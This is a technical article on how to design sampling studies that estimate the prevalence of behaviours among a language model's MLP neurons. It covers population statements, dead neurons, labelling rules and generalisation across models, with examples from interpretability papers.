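# Estimating how common a behaviour is among a language model's neurons: how to design the sampling study

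## What a claim about the prevalence of a neuron behaviour says

A transformer language model, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT and Claude, contains hundreds of thousands or millions of small numerical units called neurons. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of such a network do, and some of them study individual neurons. They collect the passages of text on which a neuron takes its largest values and look for something the passages have in common. Nobody can do this by hand for every neuron in a large model, so a researcher examines a few dozen or a few hundred, finds that some share of them behave in a certain way, and reports that share as a fact about the model. A property's prevalence is the share of a stated population that has it. Generalizing from the examined neurons to the whole model is the same step as generalizing from a thousand poll respondents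 to an electorate, and it can go wrong in the same ways.

### Neurons and their activations

A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector (a list of numbers) for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, usually called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token's vector separately. The MLP multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights to get a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to its entries, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to restore the original length.

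A neuron is one entry of the long vector in the middle of an MLP layer, after the nonlinear function. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of protein language models, uses this definition. So does *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), which studies models that take both images and text and identifies each neuron by its layer and its position in the vector. The label L23/N8079, for example, means neuron 8,079 in layer 23.

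Many recent models use a gated MLP, in which two matrices read the incoming vector and the MLP multiplies their results together. Write $g_i$ for the number that the "gate" matrix produces for neuron $i$, and $u_i$ for the number that the "up" matrix produces. The neuron's activation is

$$h_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i$$

where $\sigma$ is typically a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and squashes large negative ones to nearly zero. With $g_i = 2$ and $u_i = 3$, a common choice of $\sigma$ gives about 1.76, and the activation is about 5.3. With $g_i = -4$ the same function gives about −0.07, so the activation stays near zero for any moderate $u_i$. The output of the whole MLP is the sum of $h_i v_i$ over all neurons, where $v_i$ is the row of the last matrix that belongs to neuron $i$. A neuron with a large activation pushes the output a long way in its own fixed direction;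 a neuron at zero adds nothing. When researchers write that a neuron "fires" on a token, they mean that its activation there is large.

Since $u_i$ can be negative, a gated neuron's activation can be positive or negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, therefore count each neuron as two units, one per sign. That choice is defensible, but it doubles the denominator of any percentage. Here we count each coordinate as one neuron, whatever the sign of $u_i$.

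*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses the idea of a privileged basis to explain why one might measure individual neurons rather than other directions in a vector. If only linear operations surround a vector, one can rotate it and undo the rotation in the next matrix without changing the model's output, so the individual entries have no special status. A nonlinear function applied to each entry separately removes that freedom, which makes it plausible, but not guaranteed, that single neurons line up with single concepts.

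### Behaviours, and the case for counting neurons at all

To be counted, a behaviour must be a property that a single neuron either has or lacks under a written test. Elhage and colleagues describe one neuron that appears to fire precisely on base64 text (an encoding that looks like jumbled letters and digits) and another that appears to fire on numbers only when they count people. "Fires mainly on base64 text" is countable once someone has defined "mainly" and chosen the body of text to test on. "A person can quickly find one rule behind its strongest firings" is also countable, although whether a neuron passes depends partly on the person.

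Many neurons fail that last test because they fire on several unrelated things. The standard example is a neuron in a vision model that fires on cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and they are the main reason much of the field moved from neurons to learned features. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction is a feature. In Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, researchers split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features this way.

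For some years, comparisons clearly favoured features over neurons. Crowdworkers in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) rated random features 52.8 out of 100 for interpretability and random neurons 32.6. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which first appeared in 2024, compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons by having a language model write an explanation for each and then predict activations it had not seen. The features scored significantly higher.

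Two papers from 2026 make the comparison between neurons and autoencoder features less clear. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that random baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability and fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90, so a high score is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found anything real. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that accounts for a model's choice between singular and plural verbs. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, about 200 neurons were enough. With every other neuron held at its average activation, the model's preference for the right verb form barely changed. By this measure, neurons were as sparse a basis as autoencoder features. Arora, Wu and colleagues argue that earlier work missed this partly because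 it used the MLP's output, rather than its hidden activations, as the "neuron" baseline. That choice alone made circuits about 100 times larger. The result comes from simple template sentences and concerns how few neurons a task needs, not how many neurons a person could understand.

Shabalin and Piotrowski add a reason that matters more for counting. They trained pairs of transcoders, which are learned sparse replacements for a whole MLP layer, that differed only in their random starting point. Most features did not recur across the two runs, and for most of the configurations they tried, more than half of those that did recur matched a single neuron of the original model. A list of learned features therefore depends largely on the training run that produced it, whereas the neurons are part of the model itself, so anyone with the weights can list them all and sample from the list.

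### Three different claims

A paper that reports neurons with a given behaviour may be claiming that such a neuron exists, that a certain share of the neurons examined have the behaviour, or that a certain share of all the model's neurons have it. These claims can be worded almost identically, but they need very different evidence.

Arora and colleagues give a good example of an existence claim. They took 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", found that neuron L23/N8079 had a strong influence on the answers, and scaled its activation to between zero and twice its normal value. For most of the questions, this could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state. They found the neuron by looking for the most influential one, but this doesn't affect the claim, because an existence claim needs only one well-tested case.

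In the same study, automatic tracing returned 257 neurons with high influence for the Dallas question. From these, the researchers picked by hand 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, on themes such as Texas, state capitals and the word "Austin". The resulting share of examined neurons, 9%, is a complete count over all 257, so a reader can dispute it only by disputing the labels.

Without the restriction to the examined neurons, the statement that 9% of neurons have such descriptions becomes a claim about all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. The count does not support that claim, because the tracing selected the 257 neurons for their influence on a question about Texas. Arora and colleagues do not make this claim. Examining 2,570 neurons picked by the same procedure would not support it either. A sampling design provides the missing link between the neurons that were examined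 and those that were not. Existence claims and plain counts of examined neurons do not need one.

The only way to support a claim about a whole population without sampling is to test every member. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, Shabalin and Piotrowski report that the share of neurons with at least one closely matching transcoder feature rose from 78% to 93% as they enlarged the transcoder from about 32,000 features to about 256,000. A computer can make that comparison from the weights alone for all 10,240 neurons in the layer, so the result for that layer doesn't depend on a sample. Testing every neuron is much less practical when a person needs a minute or two to judge each one.

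### The Softmax Linear Units study

In June 2022, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic made an early and unusually careful attempt at a claim about whole models. They tested whether a change of architecture would make neurons easier to understand. They replaced the usual nonlinear function with a "softmax linear unit", or SoLU, in which large entries of the hidden vector suppress small ones. For example, (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0), and (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), but (4, 0, 0, 0) stays roughly the same. A concept spread over many neurons loses most of its strength, so training should favour giving such a concept its own neuron. The change alone reduced performance considerably, but adding a rescaling step (a LayerNorm) after the SoLU restored it.

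"Softmax Linear Units" trained a baseline model and a SoLU model at each of five sizes, with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. An eleventh model had 16 layers and the rescaling step without SoLU. The study sampled 60 neurons at random from each model, for a total of 660. For each neuron, an evaluator, one of the paper's authors, typically saw 20 text snippets, each a few paragraphs long, on which the neuron fired heavily, with the firing tokens in shades of red. After one to two minutes, the evaluator marked the neuron interpretable if a single rule or category could explain "80% or more of the strongest firings". The neurons came in random order, and the evaluators did not know which model each came from. With one evaluation per neuron, the inspection would take 11 to 22 hours, which suggests why samples in this field are small.

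In the models with 1 to 40 layers, evaluators marked about 35% of baseline neurons and about 60% of SoLU neurons as interpretable. In the 64-layer pair, the figures were 33% and 42%. For the model with only the rescaling step, the figure was about halfway between those for its baseline and SoLU counterparts.

In survey research, the *population* is the complete set of things that a claim is about, here all the MLP neurons of one model. Elhage and colleagues write that their baselines share the architecture of the company's earlier models, and *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) gives the dimensions of a model family that fits this description. Its 64-layer model has 32,768 neurons per layer, or about 2.1 million in total, while its 16-layer model has only 131,072 in total. The *sample* is the 60 neurons that someone looked at, about one in 35,000 for the 64-layer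 model. The headline figure of 35% pools 60 neurons from each of several models of very different sizes, so it is an average over several populations rather than the prevalence in any one of them.

In a *random draw*, chance picks the sample, and every neuron in the population has a known probability of selection. The 60 neurons were chosen this way, unlike the 257 in the Dallas circuit or the base64 neuron earlier in this section. The same researchers found the base64 neuron while exploring their models freely, so it shows that such neurons exist but not how common they are. Blinding kept the evaluators from favouring their own invention, which protected the comparison between the two kinds of model, but fair labelling doesn't correct a badly chosen sample.

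Another 60 neurons would have given a somewhat different percentage. A *confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty as a range, computed from the sample by a method whose ranges would contain the true prevalence in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. If the 64-layer figures of 33% and 42% come from 20 and 25 neurons out of 60, their intervals run from roughly 23% to 46% and from 30% to 54%. The two largest models then differ by only five neurons, so those data are compatible with a sizeable gain from SoLU and also with none. The evidence for a real effect comes from the smaller models, where a gap of about 25 points was consistent across sizes.

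An interval of this kind covers only sampling error. One of the three annotators marked about 20% of baseline neurons as interpretable, while the other two marked about 40%, although all three marked close to 60% for SoLU. After discussing the difference once the blinding was removed, Elhage and colleagues thought that this annotator had applied a stricter standard and been less willing to ignore small activations. The disagreement was not too damaging for their comparison, since every annotator found a higher share of interpretable neurons for SoLU. But it is a serious problem for anyone estimating the baseline prevalence itself, because the estimate halves or doubles depending on the annotator, and sampling more neurons would not change that.

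The researchers acknowledged that with more than two minutes per neuron, evaluators might have found patterns they missed or rejected patterns they thought they saw. The evaluators also saw negative examples, meaning text that fits the supposed rule but does not activate the neuron, only when one happened to fall within a snippet. A neuron that fires on a tenth of references to music could therefore pass as a music neuron.

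Elhage and colleagues raise a larger doubt in a note added after publication. They write that they have become more pessimistic about the measure, because the strongest firings only show whether a neuron sticks to one concept when it fires strongly. They had hoped that this would go along with sticking to one concept in general, but further experiments made them less optimistic, particularly about methods designed to make the strong firings look clean, as SoLU arguably is. The original paper already contained a hint of this problem. One author informally sorted about a thousand examples, without blinding, for a neuron that seemed to fire on "left" and "right", and found that after the rescaling step the weak activations were much more likely to have nothing to do with either word.

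Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similar pattern four years later with an automated test of how easily one can tell a unit's activating examples from those of other units. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features on their strongest activations, but their scores fell noticeably further than the features' when the examples came from the whole range of activation. A figure like 33% may therefore be a fair estimate of how many neurons look coherent at their strongest activations, but a poor and probably too high estimate of how many are coherent across the whole range.

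## Stating the population and the denominator

The 33% that Elhage and colleagues reported is a share of the MLP neurons in one 64-layer model, judged on one body of text. The true share could be different for another model or another text, even if every label were right. The *target population* is the population a claim is about, and the *denominator* is the number of neurons the researcher divides by to get a percentage. The two should match, and a reader can check this only if the researcher states the population.

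### What the statement has to fix

A model's name is rarely enough to identify the population. Llama 3.1 8B exists as a base model and as a version tuned to follow instructions, which have the same number of neurons but different weights. Models also change during training, and some developers publish *checkpoints*, copies of the weights saved along the way. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, trained a small model and looked for neurons that switch on and off with a token's position in the passage, whatever the text says. There were no such oscillating neurons after 50,000 or 150,000 training batches, but there were some after 300,000. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed neurons that have a close counterpart in separately trained models. Over 80% of them kept that status at later stages of training, but their number grew steadily, so the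 prevalence rose.

The precision of the weights belongs in the statement too, because people often run compressed copies of large models. Precision may not matter much, though. When Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, compressed several models from 16 bits per weight to 8 and 4, the share of inactive neurons changed by at most about a tenth of a percentage point.

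Some papers use the word "neuron" for units outside the MLP. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) counts 458,752 MLP neurons in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, plus 131,072 query, 32,768 key and 32,768 value units in the attention blocks, for a total of 655,360. If 1% of the MLP neurons and none of the attention units show a behaviour, its prevalence among all 655,360 units is 0.7%.

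The choice of which layers to include in the population can change a figure much more. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared the weights through which each neuron reads its input with the weights through which it writes its output. In Llama 3.2 3B, 25% of all neurons write along a direction that they also read, but the share reaches 50% in layers 7 to 11.

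If the behaviour depends on activations, the statement also needs the text on which the researcher judged them: its sources, its size in tokens and the length of the passages. It needs a date as well, since a developer can replace the weights in a public repository, and a website can add layers or recompute its examples, without changing the name. A usable statement might read:

> The population is all 458,752 MLP neurons in the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B (base model, final 16-bit weights, downloaded 1 October 2026), including dead neurons. We judged activity on 20 million tokens of English web text and code, in passages of 2,048 tokens.

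### The list that the sample comes from

The *sampling frame* is the actual list from which the researcher draws. Anyone who has the weights can easily make a complete one by listing every pair of layer and position from L0/N0 to L31/N14335. A frame taken from someone else's records may be incomplete. For example, a public neuron database typically shows the passages on which each neuron fires most strongly. Producing these takes computing time and storage, so the database's makers may have processed only some layers, or skipped neurons that never fired on their text.

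Suppose such a database holds four of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, which is 57,344 neurons or 12.5% of the total. Suppose also that 20% of the neurons in those four layers show some behaviour, and 5% of the neurons elsewhere. A perfectly random draw from the database will give an estimate near 20%. The true prevalence is

$$0.125 \times 20\% + 0.875 \times 5\% \approx 6.9\%$$

and a larger sample only brings the estimate closer to the wrong number. The researcher can either narrow the claim to the four layers or produce records for the other 28. A frame can also hold too much. If the database lists the positive and negative activations of a gated neuron as two entries, that neuron has twice the chance of selection of a neuron with one. Comparing the database's index with the model's own list before the draw brings both faults to light, and it gives a coverage figure to publish. (A neuron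 that turns out to have no record after someone has drawn it is a separate problem.)

Singh and Sajjad used a frame narrower than the model, examining only the first, middle and last layers to save computation. In OPT-6.7B, an older open model from Meta, the shares of inactive neurons in those layers were 23.35%, 0.24% and 0.14%. Their average, 7.9%, is not a valid estimate for the model's 32 layers. The three measurements are consistent with a whole-model share of just under 1%, if only the first layer has many inactive neurons, or about 12%, if the entire first half looks like the first layer. Three layers were enough for Singh and Sajjad's purpose, which was to compare compressed and uncompressed copies of the same layers.

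### Dead neurons in the denominator

A *dead neuron* is one that never activates on a stated body of text. Take a layer of 1,000 neurons in which 600 are dead and 100 show the behaviour, all of them live. The prevalence is 100/1,000, or 10%, among all neurons and 100/400, or 25%, among live ones. In general, if a share $d$ of the neurons is dead and no dead neuron can show the behaviour,

$$p_{\text{live}} = \frac{p_{\text{all}}}{1-d}$$

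The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison between layers. If another layer has no dead neurons and 15% of its neurons show the behaviour, its prevalence is higher than this layer's among all neurons (15% against 10%) but lower among live neurons (15% against 25%). The prevalence among all neurons describes how the model uses its capacity, while the prevalence among live neurons describes the neurons that do something on this kind of text. I see no reason to publish only one of them, since a researcher who knows which neurons are dead can calculate both without extra work.

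The formula does not hold for a behaviour defined by weights alone. A dead neuron still has weights, so a test such as Gerstner and Schütze's can label it, and it then counts in the numerator too.

Dead shares above 60% occur in real models. Voita and colleagues studied the OPT family, which ranges from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. These models use ReLU, a nonlinear function that turns every negative number into exactly zero, so a dead neuron is one that outputs zero on every token tested. On more than 20 million tokens, from sources that included Wikipedia, legal texts, code and mathematics problems, over 70% of the neurons in some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model were dead. All the dead neurons were in the first half of the network. The 350-million-parameter model had none. Voita and colleagues connect this with a small difference in its design, which applies a rescaling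 step after each block instead of before.

Most current models use gated MLPs with smoother activation functions, which seldom give an exact zero, so each researcher has to choose a cutoff. Singh and Sajjad called a neuron in these models dead if its value stayed between −0.1 and 0.1 on all their data, a mix of question sets, online comments and film reviews. In *Aurora*, Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) examined two recent open models trained with Muon, a newer algorithm for updating weights. They counted a neuron as dead if its share in the weight updates was below 1% of the average for both the gate and the up matrix, and if its typical activation was below 5% of the median for its layer.

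| Model | MLP type | Layers examined | Share dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-66B | ReLU | all | over 70% in some layers, none in the second half |
| OPT-6.7B | ReLU | first, middle, last | 23.35%, 0.24%, 0.14% |
| Phi-2 | GELU, not gated | first, middle, last | 21.51%, 0.00%, 0.01% |
| Llama 2 7B | gated | first, middle, last | 0.05%, 0.00%, 0.00% |
| Mistral 7B | gated | first, middle, last | 0.02%, 0.00%, 0.00% |
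| Rnj-1 | gated | all | 1.1% (about 5,630 of 524,288) |
| Laguna-XS.2 | gated | first only | 28.6% (about 2,340 of 8,192) |

Singh and Sajjad suggest that the smooth activation function in Llama, Qwen and Mistral explains why they have so few dead neurons. The last two rows make me doubt that a gated design guarantees this, because Dewulf and colleagues attribute the deaths to the training algorithm, under which a neuron that receives small updates keeps receiving them. They call their check of released models preliminary, partly because they could not watch those models during training. The 28.6% needs to be reported with its denominator, because it does not cover all of Laguna-XS.2's neurons. After its first layer, the model uses mixture-of-experts layers, each of which holds many small MLPs and sends every token to only a few of them, and Dewulf and colleagues found no dead neurons in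 these small MLPs. Rnj-1's dead neurons are also unevenly distributed, though less so. They are concentrated in the early layers, and under 0.1% of each layer's neurons are dead beyond layer ten.

### Why "dead" depends on the text and the rule

Voita and colleagues point out that a neuron with no activations in their data might be unable to fire, or might respond to something too rare to have come up. Suppose a neuron fires on average once in 10 million tokens, at random. The chance that it stays silent through $T$ tokens is

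$$e^{-T/10{,}000{,}000}$$

which is 61% for 5 million tokens, 14% for 20 million and less than 0.01% for 100 million. In real text rare topics come in bursts, so the chance of missing such a neuron is higher than this. If the sample has no Finnish or no chess notation, a neuron for Finnish or chess notation looks dead at any size.

How the researcher cuts up the text can also matter. Voita and colleagues found neurons that fire only on the first few tokens of a passage, whatever the source. A researcher who discards those tokens before measuring would count these neurons as dead.

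Work on sparse autoencoders has the same difficulty, and some of it can also mislead readers by calling learned features "neurons". *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses "dead neurons" for features that don't activate during 10,000 training steps (10 to 50 million tokens). The paper also records the share of features that don't activate within a single batch, but describes this figure as noisy because rare features often look dead in it.

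The best counterevidence comes from Dewulf and colleagues, who repeated their test of Rnj-1 on two collections of web text, one of code and one of mathematics. They found between 5,626 and 5,633 dead neurons on each collection, and more than 99% of the dead neurons were dead on all four. These neurons are evidently not specialized for particular subjects. But the agreement may be partly due to the test's use of a neuron's typical activation. A neuron that fires at strength 10 once in a million tokens has a root-mean-square activation of only 0.01, so it could meet the activation criterion for being dead on all four collections even though it occasionally fires.

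For gated neurons, the study must also choose which number to test. *Soft Reasoning* (2025) counts a neuron in a Llama model as activated when $\sigma(g_i)$, the output of the gate before the multiplication by $u_i$, is above zero. With $g_i = -1$ and $u_i = -5$, the usual $\sigma$ gives about −0.27 and the neuron's activation $h_i$ is about 1.3. The rule counts this neuron as inactive even though it affects the output. Such cases can matter. Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, whose effect in some contexts depends on these small negative gate values. For a survey of neurons as coordinates of the hidden vector, the natural test is whether the absolute value of $h_i$ ever exceeds a stated cutoff.

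### The rule behind "1 to 5% of neurons are universal"

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, produced one of the better-known prevalence figures in the field. They asked how many neurons in a GPT-2 model have a counterpart in other models that differ only in the *random seed*, the number that sets the initial weights and other chance elements of training. They recorded the activations of every neuron in five such models over 100 million tokens. For neuron $i$ in model $a$, they then computed the excess correlation

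$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m \in \{b,c,d,e\}} \left( \max_j \rho^{\,m}_{ij} - \max_j \bar\rho^{\,m}_{ij} \right)$$

Here $\rho^{\,m}_{ij}$ is the correlation between neuron $i$ and neuron $j$ of model $m$. The baseline $\bar\rho^{\,m}_{ij}$ is the same quantity after a random matrix has mixed the neurons in each layer of model $m$, so it measures how good a match one would find if single neurons were no different from random mixtures of neurons. A neuron counts as universal if $\varrho_i$ is above 0.5. With a baseline of 0.2, a neuron whose best matches correlate at 0.8 on average has $\varrho_i = 0.6$ and passes, while one whose best matches average 0.65 has $\varrho_i = 0.45$ and fails.

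In one medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or 1.27%, although the paper also gives 1.23%. The share was 4.16% in a small GPT-2 and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a model from a different family. "1 to 5%" is therefore a spread across models, not a confidence interval, and it has no sampling error because the researchers tested every neuron. They write that there is "no principled threshold" for universality, and they plot how the count changes as the threshold moves. The range depends on the threshold of 0.5, so quoting it without that number leaves out part of the definition.

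### Neurons that the scheme leaves out

Gurnee and colleagues also defined several roles that a neuron can play in the model's output. A *prediction* neuron raises the probability of a particular set of tokens, a *suppression* neuron lowers it, and a *partition* neuron raises one set while lowering another. Gerstner and Schütze adapted these definitions to gated neurons and applied them to OLMo-7B-0424. Of its 352,256 neurons, 349,521 had none of these roles, leaving 2,735 (0.8%) with a role.

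The 1,319 prediction neurons make up 48% of the neurons with a role and 0.4% of all neurons, so a paper that left out the unclassified ones without saying so could report that about half of the neurons are prediction neurons. The total of 2,735 classified neurons also depends partly on the researchers' choices. Gerstner and Schütze chose the cutoff for partition neurons to give exactly 1,000 of them, and they set the cutoff for prediction and suppression high enough that no neuron fell into both groups. These choices are reasonable for comparing two schemes, which was their purpose, but more than a third of the classified neurons are partition neurons, whose number was set in advance.

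Gerstner and Schütze's own scheme assigns every neuron to a class. It compares the direction a neuron writes to with the two directions it reads from, using the cosine of the angle between them, which is near 1 or −1 when two directions line up and 0 when they are at right angles. A neuron goes into a class called orthogonal output if both cosines are between −0.5 and 0.5. This class holds 192,377 neurons, or 55% of the model. Membership gives some information about a neuron, because the class has a definition, but the class also collects the neurons that fit nowhere else. Gerstner and Schütze observe that the outputs of many of its members still partly line up with a direction they read from, and concede that their cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. A lower cutoff would move many of these neurons into other classes without any change in the model.

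I'd read "classifies 100% of neurons" as carefully as "classifies 0.8%". In both cases, a useful report gives the number of neurons in every class, including the remainder, across the whole population.

### A share of activations is a different quantity

Papers on making models faster often report that most of an MLP is inactive. *BitSparse* (2026) measured Nemotron-H-8B, a model that uses the square of ReLU, and found that 92.7% of its MLP activations were zero on average. The denominator there is the number of pairs of a neuron and a token. It would be a mistake to conclude that 92.7% of the neurons are dead, or even that any are. If a share $d$ of the neurons is dead and the live ones fire on an average fraction $f$ of tokens, the share of zeros is

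$$1 - (1-d)\,f$$

The measured value implies that each neuron fires on 7.3% of tokens on average if none are dead, or that the live neurons fire on an average of 24% if 70% are dead. Because the value alone doesn't distinguish these cases, Voita and colleagues reported the share of dead neurons and the firing frequency of live neurons as separate curves.

### From one model to others

A random sample of neurons from one model supports a statistical claim about that model's neurons. It supports no statistical claim about other models, however large it is, because it contains only one model. To see the size of the problem, suppose that a behaviour's prevalence varies between models with a standard deviation of $\tau$ around an average of $p$. A researcher who picks $m$ models at random and $n$ neurons from each estimates the average with a standard error (the typical size of the miss) of roughly

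$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{m} + \frac{p(1-p)}{mn}}$$

With $p = 35\%$ and $\tau = 10$ points, sampling 60 neurons from one model gives a standard error of 11.7 points. Sampling 10,000 neurons from that model reduces it only to 10.0 points, while sampling 60 neurons from each of nine models reduces it to 3.9. A researcher also cannot estimate $\tau$ from a single model.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, makes the more general argument. Sciences that want general conclusions try to study a representative sample. Interpretability researchers mostly seem to want general conclusions too, but they examine a particular model instance, with one architecture and one set of initial weights, trained on one dataset. Nobody has worked out what a representative sample of such instances would be, so researchers struggle to name their population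 or to justify extending a finding beyond the model they studied.

Trott tested how far one simple finding carries over from one model to another in the most favourable setting he could find, the Pythia models, whose developers released nine random seeds at each of four sizes. He measured how strongly attention heads (the units within an attention block) attend to the immediately preceding token. In all 36 models, heads that specialise in this appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. Their development curves correlated at 0.99 on average between seeds of the same size and at 0.95 between sizes. The layer in which they appeared was much less consistent. In the smallest model, for instance, it was layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Because Trott studied attention heads, which he chose partly for their simplicity, the result gives no prevalence for any neuron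 behaviour. It shows that seeds can be closely alike in one property of a component and differ in another, so a researcher has to check whether the property in question is consistent across seeds.

Trott considers the objection that automated tools will soon let people examine each new model directly, leaving little need to generalise. He answers that a theory of which models resemble each other would still be worth having. For prevalence estimates, I think the objection is mostly right, because labelling a fresh sample from the new model takes a day or two and is far safer than reusing a percentage from an old one.

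A percentage measured in one model can be very wrong for another. The share of universal neurons in the small GPT-2 was more than three times that in the medium one. Gerstner and Schütze found that in gated models the neurons that erase what they detect are mostly in later layers, while in Gurnee and colleagues' data for GPT-2 they are mostly in earlier ones. Models of a single design trained from different random seeds are random draws, so nine of them can support an interval for that design. Released models are not random draws, as Trott notes, because which ones exist depends on commercial and research interests. To extend a prevalence from a few released models to "language models", a researcher has to argue that the others resemble them in whatever affects the behaviour, and a formula for sampling error cannot replace that argument.

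## Deciding whether one neuron shows the behaviour

Labelling a fresh sample of neurons requires a *labelling rule*, a written test that turns the evidence on one neuron into "yes", "no" or "undecided". The *judge* is the person or model that applies the rule. Two reasonable rules for what sounds like the same behaviour can give shares that differ severalfold, and a larger sample doesn't remove the difference.

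### A property of one neuron at a time

A behaviour has a prevalence only if each neuron either has it or lacks it, regardless of how the other neurons are classified. "Fires mainly on program code" meets this condition. Whether a neuron "belongs to the smallest set of neurons that predicts a wrong answer" depends on which other neurons are in the set, so dividing the size of that set by the number of neurons in the model gives a percentage that isn't a prevalence.

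Work on "hallucination neurons" illustrates how difficult it is to decide whether one neuron shows a behaviour. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) re-examined an earlier claim that a handful of neurons predict when a model will make up an answer. They put each question to Gemma 3 4B ten times and kept only the questions it got right every time or wrong every time. For each of the model's 348,160 neurons, they measured how much it contributed to its layer's output, both on the answer's tokens and on the other tokens. They then fitted a logistic regression, which gives each neuron a weight and predicts from the weighted sum whether the answer is made up. They used an L1 penalty on the size of the weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. The neurons with nonzero weights are the hallucination neurons, and there were nine for trivia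 questions, eight for biomedical questions and four for general web questions.

Nine out of 348,160 neurons is 0.0026%, but this is not a prevalence, because whether the regression selects a neuron depends partly on which other neurons are in the data. Suppose neurons A and B have almost the same activations. An L1 penalty tends to keep one and drop the other, because the second adds little to the prediction. If the regression keeps A, only A counts as a hallucination neuron, even though B behaves the same way. If A were removed from the data, the regression would select B instead.

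This seems to be the usual case. Cavus and colleagues examined 22 selected neurons across three sets of questions, including ten from a repeat of the trivia run. They found that 19 had a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value with at least one neuron that the regression had dropped. They also refitted the regression on resampled data and compared the lists of selected neurons two at a time. The number of neurons on both lists, divided by the number on at least one, averaged between 0.45 and 0.69. When they switched to an L2 penalty, which spreads weight across correlated neurons, at most a quarter of the original neurons were still among the top neurons. The count therefore depends on the penalty and the questions as well as the model.

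The earlier claim about prediction mostly holds, and only the neuron count is no longer meaningful. The eight biomedical neurons separated made-up answers from correct ones very well. Silencing the nine trivia neurons lowered accuracy slightly, from 49.6% to 47.2%, and Cavus and colleagues report that silencing random neurons from the same layers did not reproduce this drop.

Testing each neuron alone can make the idea countable. The test could require, for instance, that a neuron's contribution distinguish made-up answers from correct ones at least 70% of the time on new questions. A and B would both pass. This requires many tests, and if a useless neuron has a 1% chance of passing, about 3,500 useless neurons in Gemma 3 4B will pass. The study therefore needs a stricter test or a second set of questions to confirm the results.

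Defining the behaviour by rank has a similar fault. "The 1% of neurons that respond most to code" always make up 1% of a model's neurons, and the count of Gerstner and Schütze's partition neurons has the same problem.

### What evidence to show

The usual evidence is a page of the passages on which a neuron fires most strongly. Elhage and colleagues came to doubt this evidence, and a year later some of them changed their method. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that many polysemantic neurons seem to respond to only one thing when the judge sees only the top examples. The team therefore sampled evenly from 11 equal intervals between zero and a unit's maximum activation.

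An invented neuron shows how much this can matter. Suppose that its firings on a large body of text look like this:

| Activation, as a share of the maximum | Share of all firings | Share of these firings that are on code |
|---|---|---|
| 80–100% | 0.2% | 100% |
| 60–80% | 0.8% | 95% |
| 40–60% | 2% | 80% |
| 20–40% | 7% | 50% |
| 0–20% | 90% | 10% |

A judge who sees only the top band finds that 100% of the firings are on code. A judge who sees equal numbers of firings from each band finds 67%. If every firing counts once, the figure is 15%. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things, and a researcher who writes "fires mainly on code" hasn't specified which one they mean.

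Strong firings arguably deserve more weight. *Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that the largest activations have the most impact on the model's behaviour, and suggests that very weak ones may not mean much. This is right for a single firing, but weak firings can matter if there are enough of them. If each band's firings sit at its midpoint, the lowest band supplies 70% of the invented neuron's total activation, and 27% of the neuron's firing, weighted by activation, is on code.

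Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, used top examples because earlier work had found them useful, but they sometimes found that the model behaviour they wanted to understand depended on weaker activity. Sampling evenly from the bands is a compromise that includes weak firings without letting them dominate the result. If researchers also publish the share of firings in each band, readers can compute the other figures.

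Passages on which the neuron fires can show whether it fires on anything other than code, but not whether it fires on most code. To find that out, the researcher has to choose samples of code without looking at the neuron's activations, then measure how often it fires on them. The researcher also needs to test text that only resembles code, and ordinary random text, since a neuron that fires on everything would also fire on code.

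Random text alone is an inefficient test for a rare subject. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, work out how far a measured fit between a neuron and a concept can be from the true one. If the measure is a simple share of $n$ randomly chosen examples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the error is no more than

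$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

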